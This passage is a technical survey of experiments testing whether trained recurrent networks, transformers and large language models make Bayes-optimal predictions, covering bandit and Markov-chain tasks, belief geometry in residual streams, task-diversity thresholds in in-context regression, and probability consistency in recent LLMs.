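Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, on ten forecasting tasks and four bandit tasks, each 20 steps long. In a two-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it has to weigh learning more about one machine against playing the one that has paid better so far. The bandit tasks have a known exact solution, which scores each machine based on its record and always plays the one with the higher score.

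For the forecasting tasks, Mikulik and colleagues added up the divergences between the network's forecasts and the Bayesian ones. For the bandit tasks, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be equally good (if both machines have the same record, either choice is optimal). On all 14 tasks, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal policy.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, ran similar tests on transformers, with mixtures of task types. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of one unknown function and ends with a new input. In one experiment, the output is a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first weight is 3 in half the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the remaining nine weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

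Suppose that in the first example the output is 3, the first input is 1, and the squares of the other nine inputs add up to 9. A first weight of 3 is then e² (about 7.4) times as likely as −3, so its probability is 88%. The Bayesian predictor averages the predictions for the two cases in proportion to their probabilities, 88% and 12%, and updates this average as more examples arrive. The transformer's errors matched this predictor's almost exactly at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also solved for the weights implied by the transformer's outputs on 20 new inputs, and these were nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. This is evidence against the idea that a network first recognizes the type of task and then solves it, because the Bayesian average does both at once.

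They also investigated where a preference for simple functions comes from. Each function was a sum of waves. When every training function could contain all frequencies from 1 to 10, the network showed no preference among them after two examples. Another network was trained on ten families of functions. The first family contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on, so frequency 1 occurred in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. After two examples, this network favoured low frequencies, as a Bayesian whose prior matched the training data would. Training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference.

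Trained networks did not always match the Bayes policy on functions from outside the training mixture. Panwar and colleagues built functions of ten inputs from the 55 possible products of two inputs (including squares). Each family uses a different set of ten products, so there are about 29 billion families. Networks trained on only ten families did badly on new ones. As the number of training families rose to 5,000, the error on new families fell and the error on familiar ones rose, until the two were equal. A Bayesian with the task prior would rule out every family that was not in training, so these networks departed from the Bayes policy by generalizing too widely. In a related regression problem with 128 to 2,048 training tasks, networks first handled new tasks as well as familiar ones, then partly lost this ability as training continued.

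### Sources with hidden structure

Feder and Urbanke measured the Bayes gap on sequences with more structure. They define a predictor's regret as its expected loss on the next token, in bits, minus that of a forecaster who knows the sequence's source. The Bayesian predictor has some regret too, because it has to infer the source from the tokens so far. The Bayes gap is the network's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's.

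The simplest sources are coins. One network trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another trained on coins with any rate of heads from 0% to 100%. On a 20% or 80% coin, the first network has an advantage because it only has to distinguish two cases, while the second has to estimate a rate. By exact calculation, this advantage should be 2.290 bits over 256 flips, and the measured difference was 2.293 bits.

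The other sources are *Markov chains*, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A chain's transition table has one row of probabilities for each current token. With 64 tokens, the table has 64 rows of 64 probabilities, far too many to estimate separately from a sequence of about 1,000 tokens. A predictor does much better if it can use what the rows have in common. Feder and Urbanke varied this shared structure:

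- **Known encoding.** Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers follow independent chains. Two small tables then replace the large one. The code that links tokens to pairs never changes.
- **Hidden encoding.** Each of 16 tokens stands for a pair, but every sequence has a new code.
- **Shared frequencies.** All 64 rows are distorted versions of one list of token frequencies, which is new for each sequence. Transitions from one token therefore give information about transitions from the others.
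- **Separate rows.** The 64 rows have no such list in common.

The two-layer networks had about 540,000 weights, the four-layer ones 3.4 million and the eight-layer ones 26 million. The table gives the largest Bayes gap, in bits per token, across the tested sequence lengths. Where there are two numbers, they come from separate training runs.

| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
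| Known encoding | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Separate rows | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Hidden encoding | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.025 and 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Shared frequencies | 0.217 and 0.220 | 0.007 and 0.005 (eight layers) |

Small networks get close to the Bayes-optimal policy when the structure is visible in the tokens. With the known encoding, the gap for two-layer networks falls to between 0.004 and 0.009 bits after 1,024 tokens. The hidden encoding is much harder, as these results after 1,024 tokens show.

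| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret on the next token | Total gap over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| Bayesian | – | 0.038 | 0 |

A Bayesian who treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary chain, ignoring the hidden pairs, has a regret of 0.124 bits. The two-layer networks do about as well, so they seem to gain little from the pairs. The eight-layer networks clearly use the pairs, but they cannot do so by the exact method, which averages over 259,459,200 possible codes. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the network instead identifies tokens with similar successors, though they haven't tested this.

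In one run, four times as much training lowered the two-layer network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, while doubling the eight-layer network's training cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. This fits the idea that two layers are too few to represent the Bayesian forecasts, but the eight-layer networks also had a different training schedule, so the difference may not be due to depth alone. Chance in training also matters, since the two four-layer runs used the same architecture and amount of data, but one ended with nearly twice the regret of the other.

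The eight-layer network's gap per token is about ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke attribute this to the Bayesian forecast being more complex in the middle of the sequence, when it has to combine several codes that are still plausible. The forecast is simpler at the start, when it is close to the prior's average, and at the end, when it is close to the observed frequencies.

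### Predicting the networks' errors

Feder and Urbanke ran four tests beyond these learning curves. Two use data from outside the training distribution, where the Bayesian predictor itself does badly.

In one of these, they took sources with the known encoding and scrambled the 64 labels. Under the old code, the two numbers in each pair no longer follow independent chains. The Bayesian predictor can only fit independent chains, so it never learns how they depend on each other, however long the sequence. Its regret approaches

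H(u′ | u) + H(v′ | v) − H(u′, v′ | u, v)

Here u and v are the current pair, u′ and v′ are the next pair, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the values before the bar given the values after it. For example, suppose v is a new fair coin flip at every step and u repeats the previous v. A predictor that uses both numbers knows u′ exactly, so its only uncertainty is 1 bit about v′. Fitting a separate chain to each number treats them as two independent fair coins, which loses an extra bit at every step.

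For sources whose rows concentrate on a few tokens, this limit was 2.237 bits on average. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer network's was 2.309. Both predictors lost about 5.4 bits per token, not much better than the 6 bits lost by treating all 64 tokens as equally likely. Someone who knew the source would have lost only 3.1 bits.

In the other, Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both of a source's small tables after 256 tokens. The Bayesian predictor assumes that the tables never change, so it keeps counting the outdated evidence. Replacing both tables should add exactly twice as much to its loss as replacing one, because the divergence between forecasts for independent chains is the sum of the chains' divergences. The networks' added loss also doubled, and the amounts agreed with the Bayesian predictor's. Doubling alone would be weak evidence, since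 any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show it.

The remaining two tests stay inside the training distribution. When a token appears for the first time, a predictor has not yet seen what follows it. The Bayesian can still make a useful forecast from the other rows if they share frequencies, but with separate rows it can only treat all 64 tokens as equally likely. In the separate case, the network did the same to within about 0.0005 bits. To measure the value of token order, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of networks, one on ordinary sequences and one on shuffled sequences, and compared their losses on ordinary sequences.

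| Quantity, in bits | Bayesian | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with scrambled labels and even rows, after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Regret with scrambled labels and concentrated rows, after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra regret from replacing one table, after 1,024 tokens | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Extra regret from replacing both tables, after 1,024 tokens | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Gain over a uniform forecast when a token is new, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
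| Gain from using token order, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The agreement isn't always this good. When all the rows are identical, token order carries no information, and looking for information in it makes predictions worse. After 32 tokens, the networks had lost 0.067 and 0.061 bits this way, about twice the Bayesian's 0.031. With scrambled labels and concentrated rows, the two-layer network's gap was still 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, though using four layers reduced it to 0.062.

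Even so, these results support step 4 of the argument about AI, at least for small networks. Someone who knew only the task prior could have calculated how badly the networks would do on data unlike any in their training. The networks' forecasts also agreed with the Bayes-optimal ones, with a divergence below 0.005 bits after 1,024 tokens in all the scrambled-label and replaced-table tests.

This kind of prediction fails in one of the coin experiments. The network trained on 20% and 80% coins was tested on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. On such a coin, the Bayesian predictor's probability for the 20% coin approaches 1, and its regret approaches 0.151 bits. The network's regret after 256 flips was 0.130 bits. When a coin switched from 20% to 80% after 128 flips, the network's regret was at one point 0.174 bits below the Bayesian predictor's, because the network stopped predicting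 from the old bias sooner.

A likely reason is that a 20% coin almost never gives 40% heads in 256 flips, so training included almost no such counts and did not determine the network's forecasts for them. But with scrambled labels, the counts for each of the two numbers still look like those of some source in the prior. The network trained on coins of every rate matched its Bayesian counterpart on the 40% coin, where both had a regret of 0.0028 bits.

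### Beliefs inside the network

Two agents can make the same forecasts through different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the computations by checking whether one agent could *simulate* the other. Agent B simulates agent A if each of A's memory states has a counterpart in B, the same observation always moves both agents to counterpart states, and their outputs agree. Since the networks' memories are continuous, they trained a separate small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and measured the errors.

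The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks often simulated the Bayesian agent less well. A Bayesian agent estimating a coin's probability of heads needs only the counts, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same memory state. A network may store them as two different states, since the training loss doesn't penalize storing more information than necessary. Both network states can be mapped to the single Bayesian state, which then has no unique mapping back.

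In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked directly for beliefs inside transformers. Their data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden positions and emits a token at each step. The rules of the process never change, so the network can store them in its weights, but it has to infer the current position from the tokens.

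One of their examples repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Before seeing any tokens, a Bayesian gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that token is a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random bit, so the probability of a 1 next is 2/3. If a 1 follows, the Bayesian knows that the random bit comes next. The forecast is then 50%, as at the start, but the belief is different because the Bayesian now knows that a 0 will follow the random bit.

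For a process with three positions, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. In one such process, the beliefs that a Bayesian can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and recorded its *residual stream*, the list of 64 numbers at each token that every layer reads and adds to. They then fitted a linear formula that converts these numbers into three probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal.

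Such a fit could arise by chance when there are many numbers to choose from, so the paper reports several checks. The pattern appeared gradually during training. A formula fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. With the beliefs randomly reassigned to different inputs, the formula put every point near the centre of the triangle.

Shai and colleagues also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this process can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information that it would need only for later tokens. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs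 only by combining all the layers, because the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

Exact updating works through a sequence one step at a time, but a transformer's attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer computes a simpler update. It starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, equal to the change in belief that this token would justify if it were the only one. In one of the processes they studied, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each step into the past, so a token five steps back has about 5% of its original influence. The measured attention weights closely followed this decay.

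Adding corrections gives a different result from Bayesian updating. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and each of two independent clues would raise it to 80%. Updating on both gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Adding the two corrections gives 50% + 30% + 30% = 110%, which isn't a probability. In the transformer, the points after the attention step formed a fractal that differed from the Bayesian one. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, turned this into a close match for the Bayesian fractal, so the network's final result is nearly the correct belief.

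A *probe* is a formula that reads a quantity from a network's activations, and it can find information that the network doesn't use. In the bandit experiments, for example, Mikulik and colleagues found that the memories of untrained networks also translated well into Bayesian ones. They suspect that a large random network sends almost every history to a different memory state, from which a flexible translator can work out the right belief. This explanation is much less likely for Shai and colleagues' study because of its linear formula and checks. Piotrowski and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they derived the attention weights and the directions of the updates from theory and found both in the trained network. Probes of this kind also require researchers to know the true hidden positions in advance, which they don't for ordinary text.

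### Comparing architectures

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks like those in the bandit experiments; Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose memory updates depend more flexibly on the input; and plain feed-forward networks. In one task, each sequence reveals a new random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the correct forecast gives each a 20% chance of matching the next input. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible matchings and only 100,000 training sequences, so the network cannot rely on having seen a matching before.

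Agarwal and colleagues mainly compare the entropy of the forecasts. This could miss serious errors, because forecasts of 90% and 10% heads have the same entropy, so they also report the divergence between the full forecasts. It averaged 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the matching task and 0.0001 nats for a hidden Markov model with five positions. The paper also gives a total variation distance of 0.018 for the hidden Markov model. This is inconsistent with the reported divergence, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of at most about 0.007, but either figure would mean a close match.

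In the hidden Markov task, each sequence comes from a new process, whose probabilities are given at the start. The task tests whether the network can apply Bayes' rule to them, without having to infer the process or learn a prior over processes.

The architectures differed most in a recall task, where the network sees 16 pairs of symbols and then has to give the partner of one of them. Transformers were right 100% of the time, Mamba 97.8% and LSTMs 0.5%, which is about chance. LSTMs did well on the matching task but failed on the hidden Markov task, where Mamba did best. The feed-forward networks failed throughout. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Bayesian prediction involves three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking up earlier items by their content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba mostly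 lacks the last, and LSTMs have only the first.

They call this a structural theorem, but the evidence for it is experimental, and training could have caused some of the failures. Piotrowski and colleagues also cite work that found belief geometry for hidden Markov models in recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs. The results are better evidence for what these architectures learn easily at one size, with one training method, than for a structural theorem.

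### Networks as tools for Bayesian inference

Other researchers train networks to approximate Bayesian answers because the exact calculations are slow. A *prior-data fitted network*, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains on datasets simulated from a chosen prior. Given a real dataset, it can then compute an approximate posterior predictive distribution in one forward pass, without updating its weights.

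Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, apply the idea to estimating quantities such as the average effect of a medical treatment. Their transformer receives n observations and outputs an estimate b and a number V, which measures uncertainty. For a single quantity, the training loss is

½ ln V + n × (true value − b)² / (2V)

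The data are simulated, so the true value is known during training. The expected loss is lowest when b is the posterior mean and V/n is the posterior variance. Suppose that after 100 observations, the true value is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The best output is then b = 5 and V = 100, which gives a variance of 1. A bell-shaped posterior centred on 5 with the same variance would lead to the same output, so the output gives only the posterior's mean and variance, not its full shape.

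In experiments on causal inference, regression and survival times, the network generally had the lowest error of the methods compared, and its confidence regions contained the true value about as often as intended. It took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

Yan and colleagues also prove a guarantee that allows for a shift between the simulated populations and the real ones. Under conditions on the prior, the network's size and the amount of training, its estimates become as precise as large-sample theory allows for all but a vanishing share of test populations. The shift has to be limited in terms of the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of (test probability / training probability)² over the training prior, minus 1. A general inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows why this helps:

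failure rate in the test ≤ √((1 + divergence) × failure rate in training)

If the network fails on one simulated population in 10,000 and the divergence is 8, it fails on at most 3% of test populations. If the test includes populations that had zero probability under the prior, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The guarantee also requires far more simulated datasets for one particular population than for most populations. To cover most populations, the number of datasets has to grow roughly with the square of the prior's complexity (the number of parameters needed to describe a population). For the guarantee to hold on one fixed population for every network that nearly minimizes the training loss, the number has to grow exponentially with that complexity, because a single population, like a rare prompt, barely affects the average loss.

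## Experiments where small transformers depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a new task. Feder and Urbanke, for instance, drew new source parameters for each one, and their largest gaps came from hidden structure in the sources. Networks depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor in another way when training reuses a fixed list of tasks. A network can then learn either the list or the wider distribution the tasks were drawn from, and only learning the list minimizes the training loss.

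### Two reference predictors

The standard test problem is linear regression. A task is a vector w of D weights. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a standard normal distribution, and they train the network only on those. For each training sequence, they pick one of the M tasks at random and generate examples from it, each with a random input vector x and an output y equal to w·x plus noise of variance σ². The network predicts each output from its input and the earlier examples, with squared error as the loss.

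The task prior is therefore uniform over the M tasks. The Bayes-optimal prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of w:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / (2σ²))

Here Sᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far. This is the *memorizing predictor*, since it needs the whole list of tasks. The *generalizing predictor* takes as its prior the normal distribution that produced the list. Its posterior mean is the *ridge regression* estimate,

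ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with an extra term that pulls the weights towards zero.

Suppose there is one input variable, σ² is 0.25, and the two training tasks have slopes of 2 and −1. A new task has a slope of 0.8, and its first example has input 1 and output 0.8. The memorizing predictor gives the slope of 2 a probability of 97% and estimates a slope of 1.92, while ridge regression estimates 0.64. With more examples, ridge regression approaches the correct slope of 0.8, and the memorizing predictor approaches 2, the nearer training slope.

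### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on up to about a million tasks, using sequences of 16 examples with eight input variables and σ² = 0.25. They then tested the networks on the training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

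With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the memorizing predictor on those tasks but did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, they did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, so they no longer fully minimized their training loss.

For lists of up to 16,384 tasks, more training on the same tasks moved the networks towards the memorizing predictor. With 32,768 or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, on familiar and new tasks alike. Raventós and colleagues call the number of tasks at which the direction changes the *task-diversity threshold*. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences per step. Even in the standard run, each of the 32,768 tasks occurred in about 3,900 sequences, so the tasks were not rare at this point.

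At the threshold, the memorizing predictor was still much worse than ridge on new tasks, which is evidence against the explanation that a list this long is almost the same as the normal distribution. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network might remember each task only roughly. They blurred the memorizing predictor's prior by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better than this blurred predictor.

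Undertraining is harder to rule out. Quadrupling the training of a smaller network to 2 million steps didn't move its threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With fewer than about 1,000 tasks, these networks approached ridge and then turned away, and quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled how long they took to turn away. With more tasks, they were still approaching ridge when training ended, which was after the trend predicted they would turn away.

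The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ tasks when the number of input variables rose from 8 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold, while making the smaller network wider or deeper raised it. Above the threshold, networks also learned the right predictor when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, so they weren't using ridge regression regardless of the task distribution.

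Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning that it isn't Bayes-optimal for the task prior. But ridge regression is exactly Bayes-optimal for a broader prior, the normal distribution over all tasks. If every weight vector counts as a state, ridge is also non-dominated, because it is the only policy that minimizes the average risk under that prior. The threshold is therefore a counterexample to the claim that learned policies are Bayes-optimal for the task prior, but not to the claim that they are Bayes-optimal for some prior.

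The answer changes if only the training tasks count as states. Suppose their slopes are 2 and −1, and ridge estimates a slope of 4 from an example with input 1 and output 5. Lowering every estimate above 2 to 2, and raising every estimate below −1 to −1, brings those estimates closer to both slopes, so the clipped rule dominates ridge. With eight input variables, the same improvement comes from moving any estimate outside the convex hull of the training tasks (the smallest convex set containing them) to the nearest point in the hull. So a network that behaved exactly like ridge would be dominated on the tasks it trained on, and step 1 of the argument about AI would fail for those states.

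### Transient generalization

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer transformers as they trained on a similar problem with less noise. Some generalized for a while and then stopped. By the end, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 were in between.

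With 16 to 128 training tasks, a network's loss on new tasks first fell towards ridge's and then rose to the memorizing predictor's. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this pattern, called *transient generalization*, earlier. Carroll and colleagues also found it on sequences from a task that was in every training set. They recorded every network's predictions on the same sequences and reduced the predictions to the two directions in which they varied most. When there were few training tasks, the predictions moved directly towards the memorizing predictor's, whereas with more tasks their paths bent further towards ridge's before turning back.

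To explain this, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n training samples, such inference favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity, roughly as an effective number of parameters. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a λ that is higher by 50. It then takes over after about 55,000 samples. If a longer list of tasks halves its advantage in loss, it takes over after about 117,000.

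The measurements partly support this account. The estimated complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks at about the number where transience began. But beyond 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. The formula also implies that networks should always switch from ridge to memorizing eventually, but those above the threshold kept using ridge. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

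"Bayesian" here describes the training process, not the network's forecasts. The forecasts can be close to the Bayes policy for a broad prior halfway through training and for a narrow prior at the end. A prior inferred from the network's early behaviour would then give wrong predictions about its later behaviour on new tasks.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derived numerical predictions from a similar trade-off. They studied regression and two other problems. In one, each task is an urn with balls of several types, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. In the other, the network labels an item that resembles an earlier one in the sequence, and it can either recall the label from training or copy the earlier item's label.

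In their model, a network's forecast is a weighted average of the two reference predictors:

forecast = q × memorizing forecast + (1 − q) × generalizing forecast

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α) × (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, L is each predictor's average loss on the training distribution, and K is the size of its code and data after compression. The first term of η is the evidence for memorizing, which grows more slowly than N because networks use their data inefficiently. The second term penalizes memorizing for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues fit α, β and γ to the networks' forecasts.

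For example, suppose α is 0.5 and the evidence term is 5 after 10,000 steps. The table gives the weight on the memorizing predictor for two sizes of the complexity penalty.

| Training steps | Evidence term | Weight if the penalty is 10 | Weight if the penalty is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.005% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 160,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | 50% |

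Doubling the penalty quadruples the time until the two predictors have equal weight (the crossover). A longer list of tasks raises the penalty and usually shrinks the difference in loss, so the model predicts that the crossover time grows faster than the number of tasks. The urn experiments confirmed this, although the last two crossovers came later than predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on 72 combinations of problem, network width, sequence length and task dimension, with 11 training runs for each. With only three fitted parameters per combination, it explained 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions on average. It also did well on conditions left out of the fit. The mean rank correlation for urns was 0.97, and the mean agreement for classification was 0.92. In three of the classification conditions, however, they had to multiply the generalizing predictor's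 code size by five to get a good fit. The model also covers only sequences from the training tasks.

The model also implies that a network should eventually memorize completely whenever this lowers the loss, but some networks trained with a constant learning rate levelled off before that. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, though small changes to the training schedule could undo the benefit.

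Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge. They measure a network's *relative distance*, which is 0 at the generalizing predictor and 1 at the memorizing one:

½ + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / (2 × distance between the predictors)

Suppose the memorizing and generalizing predictors are 10 apart, and a network's distances to them fall from 10 and 4 to 7 and 3. The network has moved closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern with 256 and 512 tasks, and they expect such networks to memorize if training continues long enough. Raventós and colleagues based their claim on the distance to ridge, which shrank in both studies. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what would happen in longer training runs, which nobody has carried out.

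Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian "depends on the assumptions". The generalizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the distribution the tasks are drawn from, and a learner that favours simple solutions can rationally choose it. They cautiously conclude that networks are approximately Bayesian if we account for this preference and for inefficient learning.

In their equation, however, the weight q depends on the training but not on the sequence the network is reading. This implies that a network midway between the two predictors doesn't weight them as a Bayesian would. Suppose the memorizing predictor always gives heads a 90% chance, the generalizing predictor follows Laplace's rule, and q is 1/2. After one tail, the averaged forecast for heads is 62%. A Bayesian who started with equal weights would cut the weight on the memorizing predictor to 1/6 and forecast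 43%.

The averaged forecasts give heads-tails a probability of 15.2% and tails-heads 18.5%. Any prior over coins gives the two orders equal probability, so no such prior produces these forecasts. Real networks may not follow the equation this closely, since Aswadi and colleagues found that their urn networks were closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence than later. A predictor that gave both orders their average probability would dominate the averaged forecasts, but only slightly, lowering the expected log loss over two flips by at most 0.0025.

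### Sampling the implied prior

Different posteriors can produce the same average prediction, as in the earlier example with two coefficients, so the squared-error comparisons in the regression studies could fail to distinguish these posteriors.

*Predictive Monte Carlo*, Aswadi and colleagues' method of sampling a network's own continuations, can reveal such differences. For regression, they add 56 random inputs one at a time, sample each output from the network's predicted distribution, and fit the regression weights by least squares. The method requires a distribution over each output rather than a single predicted value, so they divide the outputs into 256 bins and train the network on log loss.

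The threshold and transient generalization both reappeared in the implied posteriors for regression, urns and Markov chains. For urns, comparing posteriors revealed the threshold, while comparing forecasts over the first 16 balls didn't. In regression with 32 tasks, the implied posterior first approached the posterior for the normal prior and then moved to the posterior for the list. These results make it less likely that the earlier findings came from comparing only average predictions. The match was looser for Markov chains, where a network with about 100,000 weights had to infer 90 unknown probabilities.

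These results again count against the task prior, but only in networks with many training tasks or partway through training. The eight-task regression network described earlier is harder to explain as Bayesian, because its sampled posterior on a new task matched neither reference. Even if the sampling method worked there, the network could still be Bayes-optimal for a third prior, such as one that spreads probability around each of the eight training tasks.

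### Recalling an interrupted sequence

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a departure in which the model leaves evidence unused. Each source in their data is a list of five numbers that changes at every step by a fixed rule, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection. There is no noise, so six observations are enough to work out the rule and predict everything that follows. The researchers cut several sources into segments and interleaved them. They put a label before each segment to identify its source, and reassigned the labels for every training sequence.

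When a familiar source resumes, its label is enough to predict the first new observation. That observation also identifies the source, so predicting the second doesn't require the label. The network learned to predict the second observation much earlier in training than the first, so for a long stretch it made large errors on the first that using the label would have avoided.

During that stretch, the network wasn't close to the posterior predictive for its task prior. Daniels and colleagues didn't calculate the posterior predictive, but a predictor that matched labels to sources and solved for the rule would have done better than the network. Ignoring the label for the second observation, however, loses nothing, because the first has already supplied the same information.

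The finding also bears on whether a network stores beliefs and updates them. A Bayesian who reads the label forms one belief about which source has resumed and uses it for every later prediction. Daniels and colleagues found that completely separate parts of the network produced the first and second predictions. Both parts could still give the correct Bayesian answer, but they don't appear to share a single stored belief.

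### What would rule out every prior

Showing that a network is not Bayesian for any prior requires first fixing the set of possible states, because any forecasts fit some prior if every sequence counts as a state. If the states are linear tasks, then under every prior the best prediction for a new input x is ŵ·x, where ŵ depends only on the earlier examples. Doubling x must then double the prediction, and shuffling the earlier examples must leave it unchanged. A network that failed either test would not be exactly Bayesian for any prior over linear tasks.

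However, ignoring the order of the examples isn't enough. The averaged coin forecasts above depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, but give heads-tails and tails-heads different probabilities. To check a network that forecasts full distributions, one also has to multiply its forecasts along each sequence and compare the products for different orders.

Every trained network will fail such tests slightly, so the size of the failure matters. Finding another predictor whose risk is lower by more than ε on every task is enough to show that a network isn't within ε of Bayes for any prior. Ridge regression doesn't meet this condition when the network has memorized a short list of tasks, because the network does better on those tasks.

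Aswadi and colleagues didn't check whether their own networks' forecasts were exchangeable, but they cite tests of TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for small tables. TabPFN failed the martingale test, which every exchangeable predictor passes. Strictly, this means its predictions don't match any prior that treats a table's rows as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The practical effect may be small. In another study they cite, TabPFN also departed from a weaker version of the martingale condition, but uncertainty ranges based on its continuations still contained the true value about as often as intended.

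## In-context learning and choice in large language models

Nobody can write down the prior that ordinary text comes from, so researchers can't compare a large language model's predictions with the posterior predictive for its task prior. Instead, they either state a prior in the prompt and compare the model's answers with the exact posterior, or check whether the model's forecasts agree with one another.

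### Recent models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did both in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of a full set of exclusive outcomes must add up to 1, an event can't be more probable than another event it guarantees, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

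A model that contradicts itself across chats is dominated if we add up the losses on all its answers. Suppose it gives a team a 60% chance of winning in one chat and a 50% chance of not winning in another. The two log losses add up to 1.204 if the team wins and 1.609 if it doesn't. Answers of 55% and 45% would lower these totals to 1.196 and 1.597. The architecture allows consistent answers to such a simple pair of questions, since both chats use the same weights. But the improvement is only about 0.01, so training on accuracy gives little incentive to remove the contradiction.

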